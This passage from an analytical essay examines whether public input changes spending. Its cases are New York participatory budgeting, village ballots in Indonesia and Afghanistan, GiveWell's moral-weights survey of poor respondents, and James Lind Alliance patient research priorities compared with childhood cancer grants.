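In the 2025 cycle, Council Member Diana Ayala, whose district included parts of the South Bronx and East Harlem, set aside $1 million for each area. The New York City Council reported that she added money after the vote, allocating $3.9 million in total, enough to fund every finalist. The following year, the New York City Council (2026) announced before the vote that residents would decide on $22 million, and the winning projects came to almost $25 million.

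Additions like these may redirect more money, but they also make the vote less important. If every finalist gets funded, delegates and city agencies made the real choice months earlier, when they decided what to put on the ballot.

### Effects outside the members' budgets

Both main studies cover only council members' discretionary money. Hagelskamp and Schleifer note that the city pays for most of its housing work from other budgets, and much the same is true of schools. If residents vote to fund school bathroom repairs that the education department had already planned, the department can spend its own money elsewhere. This would offset the vote even if the council member didn't, and neither study could detect it.

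Su (2026), in *Towards a "PB+"*, a working paper addressed to the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, says that some agencies have used the process to make up for budget cuts. But Su also describes two cases in which it led agencies to spend more. So many residents became angry about the state of elementary school bathrooms, Su writes, that the education department quietly raised its bathroom allocation from $70 million to $140 million in 2014–15. In one Brooklyn district, residents voted to put $250,000 towards making a subway station accessible, knowing that the work would cost $15 million. They wanted to pressure the transit authority into paying the rest, which it did.

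If the vote did cause the increase in bathroom funding, that one decision moved more money than residents allocated across the whole city in 2017. However, Su argues for a larger process and presents these cases as examples, without estimating what the agencies would have done anyway. Su also complains that the city lacks adequate evaluations of the council's process and of a separate process, run by the mayor's side of government, that mainly funds services and programmes.

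In 2026, seven of the winning projects were still for school bathrooms, at a total cost of $2.9 million. Ben Kabak, a member of Mamdani's transition team, has complained that the city uses the vote for cheap repairs it should be making routinely. Residents have repeatedly told Su that the process trained them to "think small".

### More voters and less money

More people are voting than ever, but they have less money to allocate. The figures below come from the New York City Council's announcements in 2017, 2023, 2025 and 2026.

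| Cycle | Districts | Voters | Money | Money per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 31 | 102,800 | over $40 million | about $390 |
| 2023 | 29 | over 60,000 | nearly $32 million | about $530 |
| 2025 | 24 | over 93,000 | $30 million | about $320 |
| 2026 | 22 | over 128,000 | almost $25 million | about $190 |

A council district has roughly 170,000 residents, so even the record turnout of 2026 was only about 3% of the people living in the participating districts. Voters are not a random sample of residents, and surveys of them suggest that the process has drawn many young people, people on low incomes and people of colour. Nearly a quarter of participants told researchers they were not eligible to vote in regular elections, according to Su.

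Schools received about 62% of the money in 2026, and parks and community gardens about 17%. This fits the direction of the Hagelskamp estimates, but schools may do well partly because organisers find voters there. Children can vote from the age of 11, and some council members credit partnerships with schools for their high turnout. In 2025, students at one group of schools in upper Manhattan campaigned for three projects in their own building and won the district's entire $1 million. A vote held mainly in clinics or housing blocks might have a different result.

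Public housing had the second-largest gain in the Hagelskamp estimates for 2013 to 2018, and security cameras for public housing were often on the ballot in the early years. But none of the capital projects that won in 2026 was identified as a public housing project, so those estimates may be a poor guide to the vote's current effects.

The sums are tiny for a city of this size. The 2026 vote covered about a tenth of the $255 million that all 51 council members control. The more than $40 million that residents allocated in 2017 was well under 1% of the city's capital budget, and probably nearer 0.1%. The city's separate budget for running costs is $125.84 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the New York City Comptroller, or about 5,000 times what residents allocated in 2026.

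## Asking villagers and aid recipients what they need

Village aid programmes allow a cleaner comparison than the city votes in Brazil and New York, where politicians chose whether to take part. In Indonesia and Afghanistan, researchers randomly assigned villages to choose their projects either at a meeting or by ballot.

### From the village map to the grant

In a participatory needs assessment, the people a programme aims to serve identify and rank their own needs before anyone allocates the money. Agencies often begin with a set of exercises called participatory rural appraisal. Villagers draw a map of their village on the ground, mark the wells, fields and houses, and talk about what is missing. They may sort households from richest to poorest, so staff learn who counts as poor locally. They might rank problems or possible projects by putting stones or seeds next to each one. Staff write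 up the results, a village meeting settles on a proposal, and the agency decides whether to pay for it.

Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program worked this way, though it relied more on meetings than on maps. The government started it in 1998 with a World Bank loan, and by 2005 it was funding projects in about 15,000 villages a year. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) describes the steps. Each subdistrict (*kecamatan*), usually 10 to 20 villages, received a yearly grant for three years. In every village, two facilitators, typically recent school leavers paid about $10 a month, spent several months holding small meetings in the hamlets to collect ideas. Ideas from the women's meetings went to a women-only village meeting, and all other ideas went to one open to both sexes. Each village meeting agreed on one proposal. Six representatives from each village then ranked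 all the subdistrict's proposals by cost, number of beneficiaries and other criteria, and funded them in order until the money ran out. In a typical year, about 40% of villages got at least one project.

Anyone could attend the village meetings, but on average only about 48 people did, out of a population of 2,200. Most of them were officials, neighbourhood heads or people sent by village groups. People who already held local power could therefore control the process or its benefits, a risk known as elite capture.

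### Meetings and votes in Indonesia

Olken tested whether a vote would reduce that risk. Of 49 villages on three islands, 32 used meetings and 17 held a direct vote. Each ballot paper had a picture of every project. Men voted on the village's general project, and women voted on both that and the women's project. Turnout averaged 807 people, or 79% of eligible voters. In both groups of villages, the options came from the same kind of hamlet meeting, so the experiment changed only how villages made the final choice.

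The vote made almost no difference to the type of general project. The table shows the percentage of proposals of each type.

| | General project, vote | General project, meeting | Women's project, vote | Women's project, meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 59 | 61 | 47 | 32 |
| Water or sanitation | 12 | 13 | 35 | 26 |
| Irrigation | 24 | 19 | 12 | 29 |
| Other | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

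The differences for the women's project look large, but with only 17 voting villages they could easily be chance.

Location may have mattered more to villagers than the type of project. Hamlets in the same village can be a kilometre or two apart, and almost everyone Olken interviewed preferred a second-best project in their own hamlet to their favourite one somewhere they couldn't use it. Voting did change locations, moving women's projects to poorer hamlets and general projects to smaller but more central ones.

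The results on elite capture are mixed. Olken asked village and hamlet leaders which types of project they preferred, then checked whether voting moved the choice away from their preferences. It did not for the general project, and it moved the choice of women's project slightly towards what the leaders wanted, although this result is only borderline significant. Olken suggests that leaders may have dominated the hamlet meetings in poor areas, where the women's list was more likely to include a road. Poor women could then vote for a nearby road or for something they needed more but couldn't reach, and they chose the road. If this is right, the vote gave poor women more power over the final choice, but the options had already been set.

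Leaders could also make deals around the vote. One village head had planned to steer the project to a hamlet whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded residents of a second hamlet to back the first one's project by promising to lobby the district government later for a road for them. This is similar to a New York council member using the rest of the budget to offset a vote. People in voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had tried to win their support, but almost nobody reported gifts or offers.

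Voting had a much clearer effect on satisfaction. The share of people who said the project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who expected to benefit rose by 18. Overall satisfaction with the programme rose by 13 points. About 84% planned to contribute labour, compared with 70% in the villages that held meetings, though Olken did not follow the villages long enough to see whether people actually contributed.

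Taking part apparently made people happier with much the same result. Satisfaction with the general project rose even though the type of project had not changed. Satisfaction with the women's project rose only among women, who were the only people allowed to vote on it. The effect remained when Olken controlled for the project's type and location and for whether it was the respondent's favourite. It was strongest in poor villages and close to zero in the richest.

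Most of these choices led to no project in the short run. When the subdistricts later divided the money, they funded 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects.

### The Afghan experiment

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, ran a similar test in 250 Afghan villages. The villages were part of the National Solidarity Programme, which gave grants to elected village councils. The researchers randomly assigned villages to choose projects either by secret ballot or through consultation meetings.

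Here the ballot did reduce elite capture, leaving local elites with less influence over both the type of project and its location. Villagers who voted also thought better of the local economy and of how their village was governed. *Does Direct Democracy Limit Resource Capture?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2011), an earlier draft, reports that they were more satisfied too. In Indonesia, by contrast, voting had not changed people's opinion of the village head.

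People liked voting in both experiments, but only the Afghan one found that it weakened elites. One possible reason is that only 17 Indonesian villages voted, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Another is that Indonesian leaders and villagers often wanted the same thing. Village leaders favoured roads, but so did many villagers: roads were the first choice of 61% of the men and 38% of the women in Olken's survey. Shifting power from leaders to villagers changes little when both want the same projects. It may have changed more in Afghanistan if elites there differed more from other villagers in what they wanted.

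Neither experiment included villages where officials decided without consulting anyone. We can therefore learn from them how the method of asking affects the choice, but not how much asking changes what an agency spends its money on.

### Whether villagers ask for what the agency offers

Both experiments also start from a list of options that villagers had already drawn up. The anthropologist David Mosse, who worked on a participatory farming project in western India, argues that such lists are suspect. He urged project staff to treat needs and priorities as "social constructs" in *'People's Knowledge' In Project Planning* (1995), and took the criticism further in *'People's knowledge', participation and patronage* (2001).

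The argument is roughly that villagers who meet an agency's staff soon form an idea of what it can give them. If it employs foresters and has a store full of seedlings, it will probably give them trees, so it makes sense to ask for trees, while asking for a clinic may leave the village with nothing. The staff have targets and a budget for particular activities, so they take up the requests they can meet and drop the others. The exercises also take place in public, where people with little standing, often women, are less likely to raise an awkward subject.

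This can happen without anyone lying. The villagers get something useful, and the staff get a programme that local people appear to have demanded. But the stated needs end up closely resembling what the agency already offered. So even when funded projects closely match those needs, the villagers' answers may not have changed what was funded. The same problem may affect surveys in which AI users mostly ask for better versions of the products they already have.

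The experiments can't show whether Mosse is right, because the same agency offered the same choice of projects in every village. A direct test would be to tell some villages, chosen at random, that the agency could fund a wider range of things, then see whether their lists changed.

Some of Olken's other evidence is relevant to this argument, but it is mixed. In a household survey, 23% of women and 3% of men put clean water first. Irrigation was the first choice of 36% of landowners and 15% of people without land. All these people were dealing with the same programme, so they should have given similar answers if they were just repeating what it offered. Instead, their answers fit their daily lives. Clean water also made up 27% of the women's proposals, against 8% of the general proposals.

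However, the survey asked people to rank eight types of project, such as roads, irrigation and schools. Someone whose worst problem was debt or a land dispute could not say so. In one province, North Sumatra, villages drew up their lists after learning whether they would hold a vote. Those that expected a vote listed more roads, which were popular with most people, and fewer water and sanitation projects. They seem to have adjusted their requests to fit what they thought could win. This is close to the behaviour Mosse describes, except that the villages were anticipating other voters' choices rather than the agency's.

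I think people probably have real and differing preferences among the options they are offered, but the agency largely determines those options. Participatory needs assessment is therefore a reasonable way to decide between a road and a well, but a poor way to find out whether the village wanted infrastructure at all.

People who defend participatory methods can accept much of this. An agency with money for small construction works can't provide everything, but which works it builds, and where, matters a great deal to the people who will use them. Mosse's own remedies in 1995 still involved asking people what they need. He suggested getting better at interpreting their answers and finding suitable local groups to plan with. Cornwall's *Beneficiary, Consumer, Citizen*, a study for the Swedish aid agency Sida, criticises how development agencies have used the language of participation, but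 also considers when participation can lead to real change.

Another defence of participation is that it is worthwhile regardless of its effect on the budget. *Localizing Development*, a World Bank review of the evidence, notes that people may value "the simple courtesy of being listened to". It also argues that officials who answer only to their superiors have little reason to meet local needs, so local people have to monitor them.

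The first of these claims has good experimental support, since Indonesian villagers were much happier after a vote that hardly changed the general project. But the same result is a concern for anyone who wants public input to change what gets built, because an agency could hold a popular vote, report high satisfaction and build what it would have built without the vote.

### Asking the poor to weigh lives against income

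In a village meeting, people's answers pass through facilitators, officials and other villages before they affect how money is spent. The charity evaluator GiveWell has tried using poor people's answers more directly, by putting them into the formula it uses to compare grants. The formula matters because GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in its 2025 reporting year.

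Some of these programmes prevent children from dying of malaria, while others raise the incomes of very poor families. To compare them, GiveWell uses what it calls moral weights. It gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and expresses every other benefit as a multiple of that. Consumption means what people spend or use, which for the very poor is close to their income. Until 2019 the weights came from GiveWell's own staff, who valued preventing a young child's death at 48 and preventing the death of anyone aged five or over at 85.

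GiveWell found almost no research on how people in very poor places would make the same trade-offs, so it paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask them. Between May and September 2019, IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. Their average consumption was about $297 a year. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main kinds of question and the results.

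The first kind concerned willingness to pay. Interviewers described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over the next ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15 in 1,000. They then asked how much the respondent would pay for it, in small instalments over the ten years. On average, people would pay about $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. If 200 people took the medicine, it would prevent one death on average, so the implied value of a young child's life is

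200 × $203.82 ≈ $40,763

IDinsight assumes that doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year costs about $286. Dividing $40,763 by $286 gives a moral weight of about 143.

In the second kind of question, people chose between two programmes for their community. One might save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of ten families. Interviewers raised the number of cash transfers to see when people would switch, and about 54% did. Another 8% always chose cash, and 38% always chose to save the extra life, even against $10 million in transfers.

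| | Death of a child under 5 | Death of someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |

The respondents' values differed greatly from those of GiveWell's staff. The respondents put a higher value on saving lives. They also put young children ahead of everyone else, whereas the staff had done the opposite. GiveWell had thought that poor communities might give priority to adults, who earn money and care for others.

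### How far to trust the answers

GiveWell warned against relying heavily on these numbers. Only 34% of respondents recognized on the first try that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than 2 in 1,000, though more than 90% did with at most two explanations. IDinsight based the willingness-to-pay results on the 62% who passed a set of easier questions.

More seriously, the amount people would pay did not rise in proportion to the reduction in risk. In an early pilot with 94 people, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what they would pay for it. Since the value of a life is the payment divided by the reduction in risk, the more effective vaccine would imply a value only one fifteenth as high. The figure of 143 therefore depends heavily on the reduction of 5 in 1,000, which IDinsight chose to match earlier research.

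The figure of 318 is even less certain, because it depends on the people who refused to choose cash however much was offered. They made up 52% of respondents in Ghana and 24% in Kenya. The estimated value of a life was $200,877 in Ghana and $14,499 in Kenya, with standard errors several times larger than the estimates. At $286 per doubling, these values convert to weights of about 702 in Ghana and 51 in Kenya, and the Kenyan weight is almost exactly what GiveWell's staff had chosen.

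Some refusals probably reflect a wish to look good to the interviewer, but others were clearly sincere. "Life is very important and cannot be valued using cash," one Kenyan woman said. Her view is understandable, but comparing grants by formula requires an exchange rate between lives and cash, and she denied that one exists.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle how much weight to give its answers. They should count for a lot if well-being consists in getting what you want, but if it is something more objective, they are useful evidence and not decisive. GiveWell also notes that poor people may know better than its staff how much extra money improves their lives, but that this doesn't oblige anyone to share their moral or religious reasons.

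### What GiveWell did with the answers

In November 2019 GiveWell changed both weights to 100. For young children, the new weight was a little over halfway from the staff's figure to the lower survey estimate, and about a fifth of the way to the higher one. GiveWell never specified exactly how much the survey influenced the decision. It said it had moved in this direction because of both the survey and other, independent arguments, and it chose a round number partly to show how uncertain it was.

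A year later GiveWell wanted separate weights for each age. In an internal memo that it later published, GiveWell (2020) wrote that "we don't really trust the results" of the survey as an accurate picture of people's preferences. Respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds, which was probably a fluke of small samples. So GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on whom they would save. It based 60% of the new weights on their answers, 10% on a staff member's earlier weights, and 30% on a standard health measure, the years of life lost to a death. The health measure served partly as a stand-in for the original survey because the two looked broadly similar.

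GiveWell therefore gave 70 donors at least twice as much weight as 1,820 poor people when it set the relative value of different ages. But it did not ask the donors to compare lives with income. For that comparison it kept the average of 100 that it had adopted after the survey, and the survey still has most of its influence there.

GiveWell's current values are 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old (GiveWell, 2025). Children now rank above most adults. The survey respondents wanted this, but it happened mainly because the donors wanted it too.

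### How a weight can reorder two grants

Suppose GiveWell can make only one of two $1 million grants. The first pays for malaria prevention and saves 200 young children. The second helps farmers and produces the equivalent of doubling 15,000 people's consumption for a year. The malaria grant's value depends on the weight given to a child's life, while the farming grant's value stays at 15,000 doublings.

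| Weight on a young child's life | Malaria grant | Farming grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (staff) | 9,600 | 15,000 | Farming |
| 100 (GiveWell from November 2019) | 20,000 | 15,000 | Malaria |
| 143 (survey, willingness to pay) | 28,600 | 15,000 | Malaria |
| 318 (survey, choice between programmes) | 63,600 | 15,000 | Malaria |

The order changes once, at a weight of 75. Weights of 100 and 318 lead to the same decision, so even a very imprecise survey could be good enough. If the malaria grant saved 400 children, it would win at every weight in the table, and the survey would not change the decision.

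Children who survive or avoid malaria also tend to earn more later, so placing a higher value on income makes life-saving programmes look better too. In GiveWell's example, a life-saving programme is 10 times as cost-effective as giving out cash, and an income programme is 6 times as cost-effective as cash. Doubling the value of income raises the income programme from 6 to 12, but it also raises the life-saving programme by about 20%, from 10 to 12. The two programmes are then equal, and an income programme that started at 7 would be more cost-effective than the life-saving one.

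### Whether the survey moved money

Before the survey, IDinsight (2019) expected that a big enough change in the weights could move some charities above or below GiveWell's threshold for recommending them. GiveWell said in 2019 that the new weights had not greatly changed how it divided its funding that year, and that other plausible weights would not have changed its near-term plans much either. But IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the respondents with pushing GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children.

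Both could be true. The 2019 statement covers a short list of charities in one year, and most of them may have been far from the point where the order changes. Since then GiveWell has considered many more programmes, and it now says the trade-off between lives and income substantially affects its grants. With a weight of 48, it would probably have funded more income programmes.

However, GiveWell might have raised the weight without asking anyone in Kenya or Ghana. In 2017 it had estimated the weights that governments and health organisations typically use. On GiveWell's scale, these are about 93 for a young child and 75 for an older person, so adopting the conventional figure for children would have brought it close to 100. IDinsight, which ran the survey, suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. There is too little evidence for this claim,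 because nobody has estimated which grants would have been different without the survey.

### Current use

In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight to try again. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes IDinsight's pilots in Kenya and India, which gave people more time to think and checked more carefully that they understood the questions. Neither change made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results were broadly similar to those of 2019, and about a quarter of respondents still refused to choose any amount of cash over a child's life. IDinsight recommends keeping the willingness-to-pay questions from 2019 and suggests letting people discuss the questions in groups, as participatory development projects do. It says GiveWell is preparing to collect more data.

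GiveWell has moved partly in the opposite direction. GiveWell (2025) announced an easier threshold for programmes that raise incomes. It treats saving a life as about 50 times as valuable as doubling someone's income for a year, which is roughly the staff's old weight. GiveWell explains that some donors, staff and people affected by its programmes value income more highly than its standard weights imply. Some of the survey's respondents did too, but on average they valued it less. On GiveWell's podcast, senior programme officer Julie Faller gave a simpler reason: people she respects in the field keep saying that GiveWell may be undervaluing income.

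The easier threshold did not immediately help the programme that gives recipients the most choice. GiveDirectly sends about $1,000 to poor households, who can spend it on whatever they think they need. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2025) estimates this programme at 3 to 4 times GiveWell's benchmark, below the threshold of 6 for income programmes. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its general threshold from 8 to 6, according to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of its recommendations. If GiveWell again counted income double, as in its worked example, an income programme would need only about 3.6 (6 × 1.2 ÷ 2), which is within the range estimated for GiveDirectly.

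The weight will affect more money in the next few years, but not all of it. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient Giving's total commitment for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion. Of this, $2 billion is set aside for malaria, so the funders have already chosen health over income for that part.

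## Patients' priorities for medical research in the United Kingdom

Patients in Britain can propose questions for medical researchers to study, whereas the poor people in GiveWell's survey answered questions that researchers had written. Since the mid-2000s the James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative, has helped patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions about a particular condition research should answer next. Each group that does this is called a priority-setting partnership, and it normally publishes a ranked list of ten questions. Crocker, Moore and colleagues report that more than 150 partnerships, most of them in Britain, had published priorities by 2024.

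In 2013 the Alliance became a partner of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main state funder of applied health research. But neither NIHR nor any charity has to fund the research that a partnership lists as a priority.

### How a partnership reaches its top ten

Anyone with a connection to a condition can start a partnership, as long as nobody with a commercial interest pays for it. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians runs it, with help from one of the Alliance's advisers. The group begins with an open survey, in which people write down any questions they want research to answer. An information specialist then merges similar questions and checks them against existing studies.

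Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe this check in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. A question counts as unanswered if no reliable systematic review (a study that gathers all the research on a question) from the past three years covers it, or if such reviews leave the answer uncertain. Suppose a review estimates that the effect of an exercise programme on pain is between 2 points worse and 8 points better on a 100-point scale. The partnership would keep the question because that range includes no effect. If the range ran from 3 to 8 points better, and a clinician agreed that such a difference mattered in practice, the partnership would drop the question.

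The remaining questions, often 40 to 70, go into a second survey, where patients, carers and clinicians vote for the most important. The 20 to 30 with the most support go to a final workshop. There, small mixed groups discuss and rank the shortlist, and facilitators combine the groups' rankings into one order. The next round starts from that order, and the organisers reshuffle the groups at least once. After up to three rounds, everyone meets to agree on the final ten.

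Combining ranks in this way favours broad agreement. Suppose three groups rank one question 1st, 4th and 13th, and another 5th, 6th and 6th. If the facilitators simply add up the ranks, the second question has the better total (17 against 18), although one group thought the first was the most important.

The children's cancer partnership, which began in 2019, is a good example of how much each step removes. Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues (2023), in *Research priorities for children’s cancer*, report that 488 people sent in 1,299 questions. The team refined these into 108, then removed four that research had already answered and three that researchers were already studying. After the second survey, 23 questions reached the workshop. They included five that children and young people had chosen at a workshop of their own, which Aldiss, Hart-Spencer and colleagues (2023) describe in *What matters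 to you?*

So merging questions shaped the list far more than the evidence check did. The children's favourite question, about making hospital a better experience, covers food, internet access, toys and visiting rules. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) warn in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* that uncertainties about the process itself may influence which questions are chosen, and they want partnerships to report those uncertainties.

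### What patients want studied and what researchers study

The Alliance exists partly because of a small study of research on osteoarthritis of the knee. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon and colleagues (2000) collected published and unpublished studies of treatments for the condition. Of these, 550 (59%) were about drugs and 238 (26%) were about surgery. The team then held focus groups and sent out a postal survey. Of the 67 people who replied, 24 put knee replacement first and 14 put education and advice first. Crowe and colleagues report that patients, family doctors, rheumatologists and physiotherapists all had little enthusiasm for more drug trials.

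The percentages are rough because they come from 67 replies. They also don't show how respondents would have divided a research budget, since someone who ranked knee replacement first might still want half of all studies to be about drugs. Researchers had not neglected surgery, either. Oliver and Gray (2006), in *A bibliography of research reports about patients', clinicians' and researchers' priorities*, add that few of the people Tallon's team asked had had surgery, and that these respondents did not think education worked very well. Their experience and doubts may still be consistent with their priorities, because doubt about a treatment is a good reason to want it tested.

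Crowe and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, using the lists of the first 14 partnerships, on conditions such as asthma, tinnitus, stroke and pressure ulcers. They found 126 treatments in 149 priorities and compared them with those in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials, all registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruiting patients in the UK. The table gives the percentage of treatments of each type.

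| | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18 | 37 | 86 |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23 | 30 | 11 |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, diet, care services and other | 59 | 32 | 3 |

Companies, as expected, mainly test drugs. The gap between the first two columns is more surprising, because non-commercial researchers have no product to sell. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers, who seldom ask patients or clinicians what they want to know. Stephen Holgate, a professor who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a popular subject without the asthma partnership. A funder then paid for a randomised trial of the exercises.

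Another reason is that drug trials are easier to run. A researcher can give half the patients a dummy pill, but a course of physiotherapy has no obvious dummy version, and its effect may depend on the physiotherapist.

The way funders choose projects probably matters too. Crowe and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of British non-commercial trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly waited for researchers to propose projects, and the resulting trials were mainly of drugs, and mainly for cancer and heart disease. Health departments and the National Health Service chose topics, then invited proposals. Their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and conditions, so British researchers were evidently able to study other things when a funder asked them to.

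However, the 18% is a poor estimate of how much drug research patients want. A partnership removes questions that research has already answered, so if drug companies have answered most of the drug questions, few will remain on the list, even if patients care a great deal about drugs. Crowe and colleagues also put questions that named no treatment in the "other" category, even when the answer might well be a drug, as with a question about which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia.

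The lists also covered only 14 conditions, one of them a cancer, while the trials could be about any condition. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing different illnesses, such as pressure ulcers and leukaemia. Tallon's study was small, but it compared patients and researchers on the same disease. The trial registry also leaves out much research that isn't a trial. National Elf Service's *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities* calls this limitation critical, since other types of study may suit many non-drug treatments better.

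None of this could plausibly explain the whole gap with commercial trials. The gap with non-commercial trials is smaller, and differences in classification and in the mix of diseases might explain much of it. The lists and the trials date from roughly the same years, so Crowe and colleagues could measure a mismatch but not test whether researchers later responded to the lists.

A newer comparison, by Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023) in *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, has a similar problem. They compared 515 British priorities from 2016 to 2020 with the country's spending on health research in 2018. Mental health, musculoskeletal conditions and reproductive health made up a much larger share of the priorities than of the spending, while cancer and infection made up a much smaller share. The priorities also focused heavily on managing illness, testing treatments and organising care,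 while basic research and research into the causes of disease made up a much larger share of the spending than of the priorities.

Crocker and colleagues think this means partnerships are concentrating on unmet needs. But each partnership covers a subject that somebody had already chosen, so nobody asked patients in general to weigh mental health against cancer. The Alliance also used to exclude questions about the causes of disease because funders already paid for that research, so some of the mismatch was deliberate.

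### What happened to the questions afterwards

The broadest count of results comes from a dissertation by Madeline Tatum, whose summary, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, covers 525 questions from published top tens. About 17% led to funded research, an average of fewer than two questions per top ten. About 45% led to some further work, which includes funded research and earlier steps, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals.

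Questions were more likely to lead to funded research if they ranked near the top of a list, asked whether a treatment works, or specified the patients, the treatment, what to compare it with, and the outcome to measure. "In children with eczema, does daily bathing reduce flare-ups more than weekly bathing?" specifies all four, while "How can we best support families?" does not. Priorities that contained a single question were more likely to lead to some kind of further work, but about 93% of priorities had this form, leaving only roughly 40 others for comparison.

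The questions that most resembled an ordinary clinical trial did best. The lists were supposed to draw attention to subjects that researchers had neglected, such as psychological support and the organisation of care, but questions about these are often hard to frame as trials. So funders who use the lists may still bring back some of the original mismatch by picking the questions that suit them.

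It's hard to say whether 17% is high or low because nobody has counted how many similar questions get funded without appearing on any list. The figure may also be too low, since recent partnerships have had less time to get results and nobody was clearly responsible for tracking them. Highly ranked questions could have an advantage because funders follow the rankings, or because researchers independently find the same questions important.

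*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) is the best source on the steps between a list of priorities and a research grant. It draws on interviews with 20 people who had experience of 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, three were patients who had attended a workshop, and four were researchers or funders who had worked with the lists. Both interviewers had worked for the Alliance's partnerships, and one had helped set up the Alliance, which makes their rather discouraging findings more credible.

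Researchers tended to use a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they had already planned. No interviewee reported a researcher changing plans to take up a priority or dropping a subject because it was missing from a list. Some worried that applicants made favourite ideas fit broadly worded priorities. Staley and Crowe's longer report, *More than a Top 10* (2019), adds that funders may also use the lists to justify what they already intended to do.

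This is evidence against redirection, but it is weaker than it looks. Only a few of the interviewees were researchers. More importantly, a list can redirect money without changing any researcher's plans. Suppose two scientists compete for one grant, reviewers think their proposals equally good, and one wins by citing a top ten. The list has redirected the grant, even though both scientists proposed what they had always wanted to do. Some researchers also said a list had given them the confidence to keep applying.

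Partnerships had the most influence when an organisation with money and staff took over the list. The same person led partnerships on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection. Eczema had a charity to promote its questions, but cellulitis had none, and its partnership lost momentum. Charities that fund research wrote the priorities into their strategies, invited proposals on them, or asked reviewers to take them into account. Parkinson's UK, whose list included a question about incontinence, also joined Marie Curie and other charities with a question about it on their lists. None of the charities in the study funded only research on its priorities, though. One reason, according to a university-based leader, is that patients and clinicians are unlikely to think of some basic science questions that could prove crucial to medical progress.

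Funders willing to support research did not always ask for it well. One issued a call without talking to anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could write a proposal to answer it. In another case, NIHR asked for a survey of how the health service manages continence problems in disabled children, but parents pointed out that this would miss everything families do for themselves. The parents and a group of researchers said so in their application, which succeeded, and two of the parents helped run the study.

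The hardest case was chronic Lyme disease, whose causes and treatment doctors dispute. The Lyme disease partnership could not persuade any clinical researchers to join its steering group, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities.

### Childhood cancer grants from 2020 to 2025

The most detailed check of a list against actual grants appeared in the October 2026 issue of *Health Expectations*. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) obtained details of 452 studies, for which 30 funders had awarded nearly £113 million between January 2020 and July 2025. One researcher read each study's summary and decided which of the partnership's 23 questions it addressed, as either a main or a secondary aim. A second researcher repeated this for a random fifth of the studies, and the two agreed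 88% of the time.

The table covers the top ten, plus the 11th question because it was among the five that children and young people had chosen.

| Question | One of the children's five | Studies, main aim | Studies, secondary aim | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective and kinder treatments | | 289 | 76 | £94.2m |
| 2. Causes and prevention | Yes | 63 | 10 | £16.6m |
| 3. Psychological, practical and financial support | | 7 | 1 | £0.7m |
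| 4. Faster diagnosis and start of treatment | Yes | 6 | 9 | £2.6m |
| 5. Relapse | | 36 | 8 | £9.6m |
| 6. A better experience of hospital | Yes | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| 7. Information for making decisions | | 6 | 1 | £1.0m |
| 8. Life after treatment | | 12 | 2 | £1.8m |
| 9. Treatment closer to home | Yes | 2 | 1 | £0.2m |
| 10. Links between treatment and chronic fatigue or pain | | 2 | 6 | £2.0m |
| 11. Emotional support | Yes | 3 | 0 | £0.4m |

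The children's own first choice, a better experience of hospital, received no funding. Neither did four questions further down the list, about moving from children's to adult services, the emotional wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as antibiotics and painkillers, and living with a Hickman line, a tube that doctors leave in a vein for months to give treatment and take blood. Apart from the question about causes, the children's five choices received at most £3.1 million between them, less than 3% of the total.

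About three quarters of all the studies were pre-clinical, meaning laboratory work done before research on patients. Among the studies of effective and kinder treatments, 85% were pre-clinical, so most are a long way from helping a child.

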